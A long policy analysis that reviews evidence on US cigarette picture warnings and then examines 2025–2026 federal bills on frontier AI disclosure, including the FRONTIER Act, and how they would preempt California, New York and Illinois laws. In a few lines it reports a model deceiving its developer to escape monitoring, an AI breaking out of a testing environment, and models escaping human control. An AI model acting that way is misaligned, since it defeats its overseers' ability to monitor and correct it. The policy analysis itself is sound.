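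About half the smokers got one of four picture warnings on the top half of the front and back of their packs. Each combined a sentence from the 2009 act with an image the FDA had originally proposed. The researchers left out the quit-smoking phone number, which had caused trouble in court, and avoided images of rare conditions. The other smokers got one of the four 1984 warnings on a sticker that covered the existing warning on the side of the pack. Giving this group stickers too was a sensible precaution, since any new sticker might draw attention for a while.

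| Outcome over four weeks | 1984 text | Picture warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped smoking for at least a day in an attempt to quit | 34% | 40% |
| Had not smoked for the last seven days of the trial | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Cigarettes forgone in the past week, on average | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm from smoking, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The difference in quit attempts is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for seven days without smoking is less certain, because its margin of error ranges from almost no difference to more than double the odds.

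In the best American trial, shown in the last row, picture warnings prompted more smokers to try to quit but did not make smoking seem any more dangerous to them. The smokers also reported more fear and disgust, thought about the warnings more and talked about them more with other people. Brewer and colleagues think these reactions may explain the effect. The result is awkward for the FDA, which had justified its 2020 rule as a way to improve understanding, not to get people to quit. But the trial did not test knowledge of particular diseases, so it does not contradict the Canadian evidence on impotence.

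The trial also changed the warnings' size, position, wording and picture all at once. It is therefore a good test of the whole package Congress ordered, but it cannot show how much the pictures contributed and is a poor guide to whether large text alone would have worked. The smokers reported their own quit attempts, knew the study was about labels, and earned up to $200 for taking part. They may also have been unusually interested in quitting, since over a quarter had tried in the month before the trial began. Four weeks is too short to tell whether the warnings would lose their effect or whether those who quit stayed off cigarettes.

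Two earlier trials, of 56 and 202 smokers, found no effect on smoking, but trials that small could easily miss a difference of six percentage points.

A later null result is harder to dismiss. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) studied daily US smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, some received cigarettes in specially made packs with Australian images of a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby and a hole in a smoker's throat (*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers*). Others got plain packs with the American text warnings or kept their usual brand. Smokers with the picture packs found their cigarettes less appealing and thought more about quitting, but they did not quit more often or smoke less.

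Both results can be right. Picture warnings may prompt smokers who are already considering quitting to make an attempt, but have little effect within three months on those who are not. The benefit would then be real but smaller than a simple reading of the 2016 trial suggests, because many smokers at any given time have no plans to quit.

### The dispute over Canada's smoking rate

Researchers cannot run a trial that puts new labels on every pack in a country, so estimates of how picture warnings affect national smoking rates rely largely on Canada, which introduced the warnings at the start of 2001. The estimates vary widely, mainly because researchers made different assumptions about how Canadian smoking rates would have changed without the pictures.

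For its 2011 rule, the FDA took smoking rates and cigarette taxes in Canada and the United States before 2001 and used them to project each country's smoking rate through 2009. Canadian smoking fell well below its projection, which might look like the effect of the warnings. But American smoking also fell well below its projection, without any new warnings. The FDA subtracted the American shortfall from the Canadian one and attributed what was left to the pictures:

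effect = (actual − projected rate in Canada) − (actual − projected rate in the US)

The result was a reduction of 0.088 percentage points in the American smoking rate. That is about 0.4 percent of the rate, or roughly one smoker in 250, though the D.C. Circuit called it 0.088 percent.

Jidong Huang, Frank Chaloupka and Geoffrey Fong reworked the estimate in 2014 using the same smoking rates. They put both countries and all the years from 1991 to 2009 into a single difference-in-differences model, rather than projecting the 1990s forward. They used it to test whether the gap between the two countries changed after 2000, after allowing for cigarette prices and the general downward trend. They found that Canada's smoking rate was 12 to 20 percent lower than it would have been without the warnings. The same effect in the United States would have lowered the smoking rate by 2.9 to 4.7 percentage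 points, at least 33 times the FDA's figure.

The FDA's method was fragile because it projected a trend from a few years in the 1990s, so a small error in the slope became a large one by 2009. When Huang and colleagues replaced taxes with the prices smokers paid, or used different years, the FDA's approach gave very different answers, some in the opposite direction. In *An Evaluation of FDA's Analysis of the Costs and Benefits*, Chaloupka, Warner and Acemoğlu report that a group of economists who met in early 2014 also concluded that the FDA had greatly underestimated the benefits. Chaloupka worked on both critiques, so they are not fully independent.

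But the large number isn't necessarily right just because the small one is unreliable. The 2014 model counts any change in the gap between the countries as an effect of the warnings unless prices and trends explain it. Canada was also changing other policies. Few Canadians had legal protection from smoke in workplaces and enclosed public places at the start of the decade, but by 2009 every province provided it. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this problem but thought American policies had tightened about as much.

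*Are Graphic Warning Labels Stopping Millions of Smokers?*, a comment on their study, argues that the result may be a spurious correlation, partly because smoking rates in neighboring years are closely related. Nineteen annual figures therefore contain much less information than nineteen independent ones, and a model that ignores this will make a chance pattern look statistically significant. The comment claims only that the warnings' effect remains uncertain, not that they had none.

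The other difficulty is separating the effect of the warnings from that of rising prices. Irvine and Nguyen point out that the real price of cigarettes in Canada rose by almost 70 percent in the three years after December 2000, just as the pictures appeared. Under a cautious assumption about how smokers respond to prices, this increase alone would have cut consumption by about 14 percent, close to the whole effect that Huang and colleagues credited to the warnings. A small error in measuring prices or their effect could easily lead researchers to credit the labels with some of that fall.

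Irvine and Nguyen also distrust the surveys, since one national survey put Canada's 2001 smoking rate at 21.7 percent and another at 26 percent. They instead used manufacturers' monthly shipments to retailers from 1995 to 2005, and looked for either a sudden drop in January 2001 or a faster decline afterward, but found neither. Shipments fell by only 1.7 percent in 2001, then by almost 15 percent over the next two years as prices climbed.

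Their conclusion that Americans should expect no notable decline is a little too confident. Their main estimates of the immediate change are drops of about 4 to 6 percent, with margins of error that include both zero and a drop of 10 percent. If picture warnings had cut sales by 5 percent, a worthwhile amount for such a cheap policy, this method would probably not have detected it.

Other studies of Canada have mixed results on whether graphic warnings reduced smoking. *Global Health Warnings on Tobacco Packaging* (Gospodinov and Irvine, 2004) detected no effect on the smoking rate, though it compared only the six months before and after the change. *The effect of graphic cigarette warning labels on smoking behavior* (Azagba and Sharaf, 2013) followed the same Canadians over a decade and found fewer smokers and more quit attempts. *The Differential Impact of the 2000 Canadian Graphic Warning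 Label Policy* (Usidame, Meng and colleagues, 2022) compared Canada with the United States from 1999 to 2004. Smoking fell from 23.7 to 18.6 percent in Canada and from 21.7 to 20.0 percent in the United States. The Canadian figures come from the survey that showed the unusually low rate in 2001.

| Study | What it compared | Estimated effect of Canada's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2011 | Each country's smoking rate with its own projection | About 0.4% fewer smokers |
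| Huang and colleagues, 2014 | Both countries in one model, 1991–2009 | 12–20% fewer smokers |
| Gospodinov and Irvine | Canadians six months before and after | None detected |
| Azagba and Sharaf | The same Canadians, 1998–2008 | 13% lower odds of smoking |
| Usidame and colleagues | Both countries, 1999–2004 | 16% lower odds of smoking |
| Irvine and Nguyen | Monthly sales, 1995–2005 | 4–6% lower sales, not clearly different from zero |

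A rough check against the 2016 American trial suggests that the largest estimates are too high. Huang and colleagues estimated that picture warnings introduced in 2012 would have left the country with 5.3 to 8.6 million fewer smokers in 2013, out of about 44 million adult smokers at the time. If all of them had responded like the trial's participants, an extra 1.9 percent, or about 830,000 people, would have stopped for a week, and many would have relapsed. The true figure could be higher, because warnings work for longer than the trial's four weeks and may keep some people from starting, but a tenfold difference within a year or so is hard to believe.

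The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, still repeats the large estimate in a 2026 fact sheet. It also cites a smaller projection, that picture warnings would cut smoking by 5 percent within a few years and prevent 652,800 deaths over fifty years. The smaller projection is at least compatible with most of the evidence, though it too assumes that the warnings would work in the United States as they have in other countries.

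Supporters of the warnings sometimes admit that their effect is hard to isolate. Rob Cunningham of the Canadian Cancer Society told CCentral, a trade publication for convenience stores, that too many other policies had changed at the same time to quantify it. He argued that tobacco companies would not have fought the warnings so hard if the warnings had no effect. The companies' long resistance is some evidence that they expected to lose sales, but they also had reason to protect the pack space they use for branding.

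### Fewer smokers under the old label

About 30 percent of American adults smoked in 1985, when the current warnings first appeared, and fewer than 12 percent did in 2022. The 1984 text was in force throughout this decline. Canada, which had picture warnings for the last two decades of that period, had almost the same smoking rate in 2022, about 11 percent.

The comparison is crude, since the two countries differ in taxes, in the age groups their surveys cover and in how they regulate e-cigarettes. But it shows that a country can reduce smoking without a good cigarette label. Higher prices, smoking bans and public campaigns reached Americans regardless of the label on the pack. Brewer and colleagues cite estimates that one federal advertising campaign, Tips from Former Smokers, led to 1.64 million attempts to quit and 220,000 successes. Three months of those advertisements cost $54 million.

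The economist Donald Kenkel describes the research as mixed on whether tobacco policies caused the decline in smoking or whether smoking was already going out of fashion. Taxes and smoking bans vary from state to state, which allows many comparisons. If researchers still cannot settle the question for those policies, they have little chance of settling it for a label that was the same everywhere. Federal preemption made the evidence worse by barring states from requiring their own warnings, because researchers could have compared a state that had its own warning with the rest of the country.

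It is fair to blame the unchanged label for how few smokers noticed the warning and for some of the ignorance about less familiar diseases. It probably also led to fewer attempts to quit, especially after 2012, when picture warnings were due. The evidence supports only a weaker claim for the years before 2012, because the most likely alternative then was larger or newer text, and no trial has compared such text with the American label on real packs. Estimates of lives lost to the delay depend on which Canadian study they use.

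The effect on people who had not yet started smoking is the largest unknown. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a 2012 systematic review, found too little evidence to quantify how warning labels change smoking rates, and no studies of whether they keep people from starting. Teenagers had the most to gain from a warning about addiction, but almost nobody had measured how the lack of one affected them.

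## 2025 to 2026: federal frontier AI disclosure bills that would displace state laws

Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to explain how they guard against disasters. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried to displace such laws, at first with almost nothing to replace them and later with federal disclosure rules. The later proposals differ on who could update the rules, whether states could require more, and whether the limits on states would expire.

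All of these laws and bills cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes any later training the developer does on an existing model.

### What the three state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws with the first major House draft by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. In July, the sponsors of a federal bill listed SB 315 among the state statutes they wanted to displace, but that does not prove the governor had signed it.

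All three require the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework. It explains how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury.

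| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, and require companies to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York lets an agency write rules under its law, while California requires officials to recommend updates to its law's main definitions.

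A company could satisfy most of these duties by following the strictest version of each, for instance by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The complaint that states are creating a confusing patchwork is therefore weak so far for frontier disclosure. It is stronger as a prediction, because nothing prevents more states from each requiring a different document.

### The moratorium, the executive order and the White House framework

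The first federal attempt would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Donald Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides it.

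On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had her own broad bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The most detailed proposals on frontier disclosure came from two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that she joined him after the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were announced.

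### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they called "the start of a serious national conversation". The draft also covered job training, cybersecurity and research, but most of the debate was about its rules for frontier developers.

The draft copied much of the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have a year from the law's passage to publish a framework, and would have to follow it. Anyone with more than $50 million in revenue who trained a frontier model would have to publish a report when releasing the model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

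The draft also required large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. Under the state laws, by contrast, a company could publish a weak framework and fully comply with it.

Congress would set the definitions in the statute, including the computing threshold and the revenue figures. The Commerce Department could write rules on the quality of the documents and on how companies assess catastrophic risk, but it could not change who was covered. From 2028, the director of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would send Congress yearly recommendations for updating the definitions, along with a list of any gaps in the center's legal powers.

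The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) stated that the Commerce Department could issue rules "updating key statutory definitions", but the draft did not let the department update the thresholds. The department could only set criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework was large enough to trigger new disclosures.

Under the draft bill, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. They could still regulate what happened after a model was released, and their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

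This bar covered more than catastrophic risk. Trahan's office expected it to override a California law that makes developers of any size summarize their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The office put the three frontier laws in a separate category, saying the draft would "federalize" them. That may explain why the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. But in practice, states could no longer have enforced their own versions.

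Development would also have been hard to distinguish from deployment. A state may regulate how a company offers a chatbot to children, but its rule might force the company to train the underlying model differently. The Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes over such laws.

The draft's transparency duties, the department's power to write rules about them, and the bar on state laws would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office said this would force Congress "to remain engaged". Both sides would lose something if Congress did nothing, since companies would again face state laws and supporters of regulation would lose the national rules.

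However, the first frameworks would not have been due until the end of the first of the three years, so Congress would have had only about two years of published documents by which to judge the system.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and announced it five days later. According to a release carried by Capitol Releases, they had narrowed its preemption of state law in response to comments. The preemption covered fewer subjects than before, but it no longer had an end date.

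| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can change the coverage thresholds | Congress only | An agency can raise them, but only Congress can lower them |
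| Rules on the content of frameworks | Allowed, for three years | Required within 180 days and reviewed every year |
| What states may not do | Specifically regulate the development of AI models | Put new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
| When the bar on states ends | After three years | Never |

The bill has three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are following it, and register with the government. They must normally also send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years,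 must also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online analysis of the bill, puts roughly five companies in this top tier.

The same analysis described the closing of a loophole in the June draft as an improvement. That draft based coverage on revenue alone, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could have trained frontier models without having to disclose anything. Under the July bill, the basic duties would apply to it as soon as it crossed the computing threshold.

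The sponsors also took several features from the stricter state laws, including the 72-hour deadline, the compliance audit and the ownership filings. The definition of a critical safety incident now included a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill no longer included the June draft's protection for whistleblowers.

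### What an agency could change

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another online commentary, points out that a single line among the bill's definitions creates this post. The bill gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to produce the main regulations. It authorizes no funding for the office beyond registration fees to cover the cost of the registry. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for the center that would have done similar work.

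The Under Secretary's widest power is over what frameworks must contain. The bill lists nine topics that each framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response. The regulations must address all of them "at a minimum", which suggests that the Under Secretary could add others. The yearly review could tighten or loosen the requirements.

The bill may have a gap in how it enforces these regulations. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says frameworks must conform to them. But the section that requires companies to publish frameworks refers only to its own list of topics, and the penalties are for violating that section. A company fined for ignoring a stricter regulation could argue that it had satisfied the statute. Congress could fix this by adding one phrase.

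The Under Secretary has much less freedom over who is covered, because the bill allows only an "increase" in the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on "whether an increase is warranted". Raising a threshold reduces the number of models or companies covered, and lowering one would take a new act of Congress.

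This makes sense if the main danger is that the law will cover too much. Computing power gets cheaper, so a threshold that only a few companies can reach today may cover universities and small firms in a few years. But researchers also find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If a better method halved the computing needed, a developer could match a model that now takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations with 7.5 × 10^25. The new model would be just as dangerous but fall below the threshold.

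The bill partly accounts for this problem. It directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Better algorithms would often justify lowering the computing threshold, but the bill does not allow this. A company could challenge a lower threshold by citing the word "increase", which is harder to interpret broadly than "adjust" in the tobacco law.

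The statute also defines catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways, and the Under Secretary could not add a fourth: by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

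The July bill would not require anyone to tell Congress that the definitions had become outdated. The June draft required yearly recommendations on that subject and a yearly summary of safety incidents, without company names, but the July bill kept only the summary. Congress's audit office would also report every year, but only on the market for verification organizations.

### What states could no longer do

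Section 9 of the bill would prevent states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification related to those risks, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The clause is less clear than the sponsors' aim because "new" could mean duties that federal law does not already impose or duties that a state creates after the bill passes. Under the second reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53, though the clause bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it also covers existing laws. A court would probably have to decide which reading applies.

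If the clause does cover existing laws, it would take effect before some of the federal rules meant to replace them. The clause has no delayed start date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. During that year, California could not enforce its own framework requirement, and no federal one would apply yet. Companies might leave their existing frameworks online, but they would have no legal duty to do so.

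The framework duty would begin even if the Under Secretary missed the deadline for regulations, because the bill itself lists the required topics. The duty to hire a verification organization, however, would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the office never licensed any, the largest companies would never have to undergo this assessment, and states still could not require assessments of their own.

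The bar on state requirements also covers more developers than the federal duties do. A company that trains a frontier model after spending $600 million on AI over three years would have to publish a report on the model, but not a framework, because its spending is below the $1 billion threshold. A state could not require a framework from it either. If the Under Secretary later raised the threshold to $2 billion, companies that spent between $1 billion and $2 billion would no longer have to publish a framework under federal law, and states still could not require one.

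The mismatch is greatest for incident reporting. The federal reporting duty covers only frontier models, but the bill bars state rules on "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size. A state probably could not require smaller developers to report such incidents.

States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set conditions for the systems their own agencies buy. The bill's limits on state disclosure rules depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, so a state could probably still make developers publish information about a hazard outside that definition, such as a model's effect on users' mental health. The California law on training data might survive for the same reason.

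The July bill's effect on lawsuits for damages is less clear. Trahan's office had said the June draft would preserve product liability claims. The July bill does not mention them, though courts would probably treat ordinary liability rules as general laws. Under the bill, someone injured in a catastrophe could sue the verification organization that approved the model only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

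States would also help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would make enforcement less dependent on one federal administration, but it would give states no say over what companies have to disclose.

### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that replaces the bar with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

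The change would reverse the effect of Section 9. If Congress passed the rest of the bill as it stood in July, developers everywhere would have to report incidents within 72 hours, making California's 15-day rule redundant. Illinois could keep any part of its audit requirement that was stricter than the federal one. A state could also require frameworks from companies below the federal spending threshold, or cover smaller models if dangerous ones became cheaper to train.

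Much would depend on how the final text defines a more protective law. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it is harder to say whether a state law is more protective if it requires a different kind of safety test, or if it makes a company publish details that the federal bill lets it redact for security reasons. If the text gave no method for deciding, companies and states would argue about it in court.

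A floor would also make the missing end date less important because, unlike a permanent bar on state laws, it would let states respond if the federal rules became outdated. People in states without stronger laws would still have only the outdated federal rules.

### Support and opposition

The sponsors argue that only a law written by both parties will last. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the July bill, said in a release from Representative Lori Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. She thought the public should hear about such incidents. A national law would bring that disclosure to every state, including the many without a similar law.

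The industry's leading argument for preemption is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

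These figures are little help in estimating what the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would save. The estimated savings depend on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and they come from displacing state AI laws in general. The act would displace only a narrow set of duties on developers, and most of the 131 laws probably concern other things. The association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

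State legislators have mostly responded by passing more laws. Illinois passed SB 315 ten months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification organizations in 2026. In Connecticut, the trade association asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

Safety groups criticized both versions. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the July bill an improvement but objected to its limits on states and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

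Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That fairly described its effect on state frontier AI laws, at least for three years. Her claim that states would get "nothing in return" was unfair, because the draft would have created disclosure duties in all fifty states and a system of independent verification that none of the three state laws contains.

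Members of both parties also objected. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI criticized the draft as inadequate. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, rejected preemption outright. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, reports that many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee or the House.

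### The next Congress

If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session of Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have a majority in the new House, which makes a permanent bar on state laws harder to pass there. That probably explains part of Trahan's move to a floor, although safety groups had also criticized her for months.

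A federal floor is also politically difficult because companies want a federal law mainly to avoid following different rules in different states. If states could still add requirements, companies would take on new federal duties and gain little uniformity. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the industry would accept a floor at all, or would offer audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections in exchange for a real bar on state requirements. The White House wants a single, light standard, and the president can veto a bill that does not provide one.

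One possible compromise is to put an end date on the bar on state laws. The June draft showed that both sponsors could accept a three-year bar, and Democrats who oppose a permanent one might accept a temporary one if the federal duties were strong. If Congress passes nothing, developers will remain subject to state laws, and the Justice Department can keep challenging those laws in court.

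## What the cigarette record implies for an AI disclosure standard, and where it does not fit

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as introduced in July 2026 and the law later missed something dangerous, much of what followed would depend on the bill's wording, as it did with cigarettes.

### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose the bill becomes law in March 2027. Two years later, a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the amount that would make it a frontier model. Because training methods have improved, the model can do what only the largest models could do in 2027, including giving real help to someone building a biological weapon.

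If the company has never trained a larger model, it has no duties under the law. If it is one of the big laboratories, it already publishes a framework, but the House bill text requires the framework to cover only "each frontier model", so the company could leave out the smaller model.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could only raise the computing threshold. The duty to cover every model presenting catastrophic risk doesn't imply a power to lower the threshold, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A model below the threshold therefore can't present catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, however dangerous the model is.

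The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. This power also covers only frontier models, except that an order against a frontier model extends to any later model trained largely on its outputs, even a small one. Even then, the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them.

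Other federal officials might improvise, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 when it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would not protect smaller models, so the government could still use export controls on models the law had missed, without the bill's hearings and deadlines.

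Congress could solve the problem by replacing "increase" with "change". An amendment would probably start in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which received the original bill, according to LegiScan.

### Who could sue, and what states could do

Health groups sued and forced the FDA to write its second picture rule because Congress had ordered the agency to issue one. A similar suit to lower the computing threshold would fail, since a court can't order an official to do something the statute does not allow. A safety group might sue if the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline for the framework rules or skipped a review of the thresholds, but in that review the Under Secretary only has to decide whether to raise them. The Justice Department and state attorneys general could sue developers that broke the law, but this developer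 has not broken it. The developer would have a strong case against any official who tried to lower the threshold.

People injured by the model could probably still sue under ordinary state liability law, as smokers did. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the threat of one deters a company less if the damages would exceed everything it owns, as they could in a disaster with thousands of victims.

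It is less clear whether a state could require disclosure. The bill bars state rules on disclosing the catastrophic risks of "an AI model", with no minimum size. California could argue that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so the bar does not cover a framework requirement for smaller models. The developer would answer that Congress wrote "an AI model" because it wanted a broader bar. California has the better argument, because a defined term normally keeps its definition throughout a statute, but it might take years to win.

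The bar on state incident reporting is harder to avoid because it does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. California might therefore be able to require the company to publish a safety plan for the model, but not to report the model's theft.

States would also have trouble avoiding the bar by regulating sales. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which Bullock discusses in connection with the June draft, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, a power federal law reserved to the federal government. A ban on selling AI models without a published framework could fail for the same reason.

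The bill does, however, let states set conditions for the AI systems their own agencies use. California could refuse to buy from any developer whose framework left out its smaller models. The states used a similar approach in the 1998 tobacco settlement. But a purchasing condition would influence only companies that wanted to sell to the state.

### An incident the definition leaves out

The gap is wider if a model is large enough to be covered but causes a kind of harm the bill excludes. Suppose a frontier model trades shares without supervision and sets off a crash that wipes out $50 billion in market value. The bill treats property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, but its definition of property excludes "the loss of value of equity". The developer would not have to report the crash as a critical safety incident unless it had also lost control of the model or the model had deceived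 it to escape monitoring.

The Under Secretary could demand more information in incident reports but could not add a new type of incident. The federal bar on safety-incident rules would probably block a state from requiring a report. Financial regulators could still investigate the trading under existing law, but no AI agency would be entitled to an account of how the model had behaved.

This is the closest parallel to the cigarette label, which left out stroke while federal law kept New York City from requiring a sign about it.

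### How much could change before Congress acts

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and it looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend lasted for three years, there would be ten doublings:

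36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10, and 2^10 = 1,024

That is roughly a thousandfold increase over the life of the bar on state laws in the June draft.

METR's tasks are largely software problems, so the trend may be a poor guide to biology or persuasion, and a thousandfold increase in task length does not make a model a thousand times more dangerous. In November, the best public models could handle tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. A thousand times that is about 14 years of full-time work, far beyond anything METR has tested. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's estimate in early 2025 was seven months, which would give a 35-fold increase over three years.

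Even at the slower rate, task length would grow about tenfold in the two years between reviews of the thresholds. Congress took longer than that, three years, to respond to the FTC's 1981 study of cigarette warnings, and that was one of its quicker revisions.

### Drafting choices and their costs

The FRONTIER Act repeats some of the features that kept the 1984 warnings in place and avoids others.

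| What kept the cigarette warnings in place | Nearest feature of the FRONTIER Act | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Congress wrote the exact sentences | Congress defines the covered models and risks, but framework topics are more open | Let the agency add a model because of what it can do |
| The FDA may only "adjust" the labels | The agency may only "increase" the thresholds | Let the agency move them in either direction |
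| The nine new warnings could not start without a picture rule | The bar on states starts before the federal framework duty | Start each part of the bar when the matching federal duty starts |
| Congress did not have to answer the agencies' reports | Congress does not have to answer the yearly incident summary | Put agency recommendations into effect unless Congress rejects them |
| The bar on other pack warnings never expires | The bar on state rules never expires | End the bar on a fixed date |

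**Fixed lists.** A computing threshold is useful because a company can work out before training a model whether the law will apply. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) defended numerical thresholds in comments to a California policy group because they help keep regulation proportionate. It also warned that computing thresholds may become obsolete.

A test of what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to run it, and companies would dispute the results. A small firm might not learn that it had legal duties until after it had released a model. Congress could limit this uncertainty by keeping the threshold as the normal rule and letting the agency add individual models after publishing its reasons.

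The bill's present wording lets an official who dislikes the law shrink it, but no official can extend it in response to a worrying new model. An agency that could lower the threshold could also burden firms that pose little risk, which is a fair reason to require evidence and advance notice. The bill already delays any change for at least 180 days.

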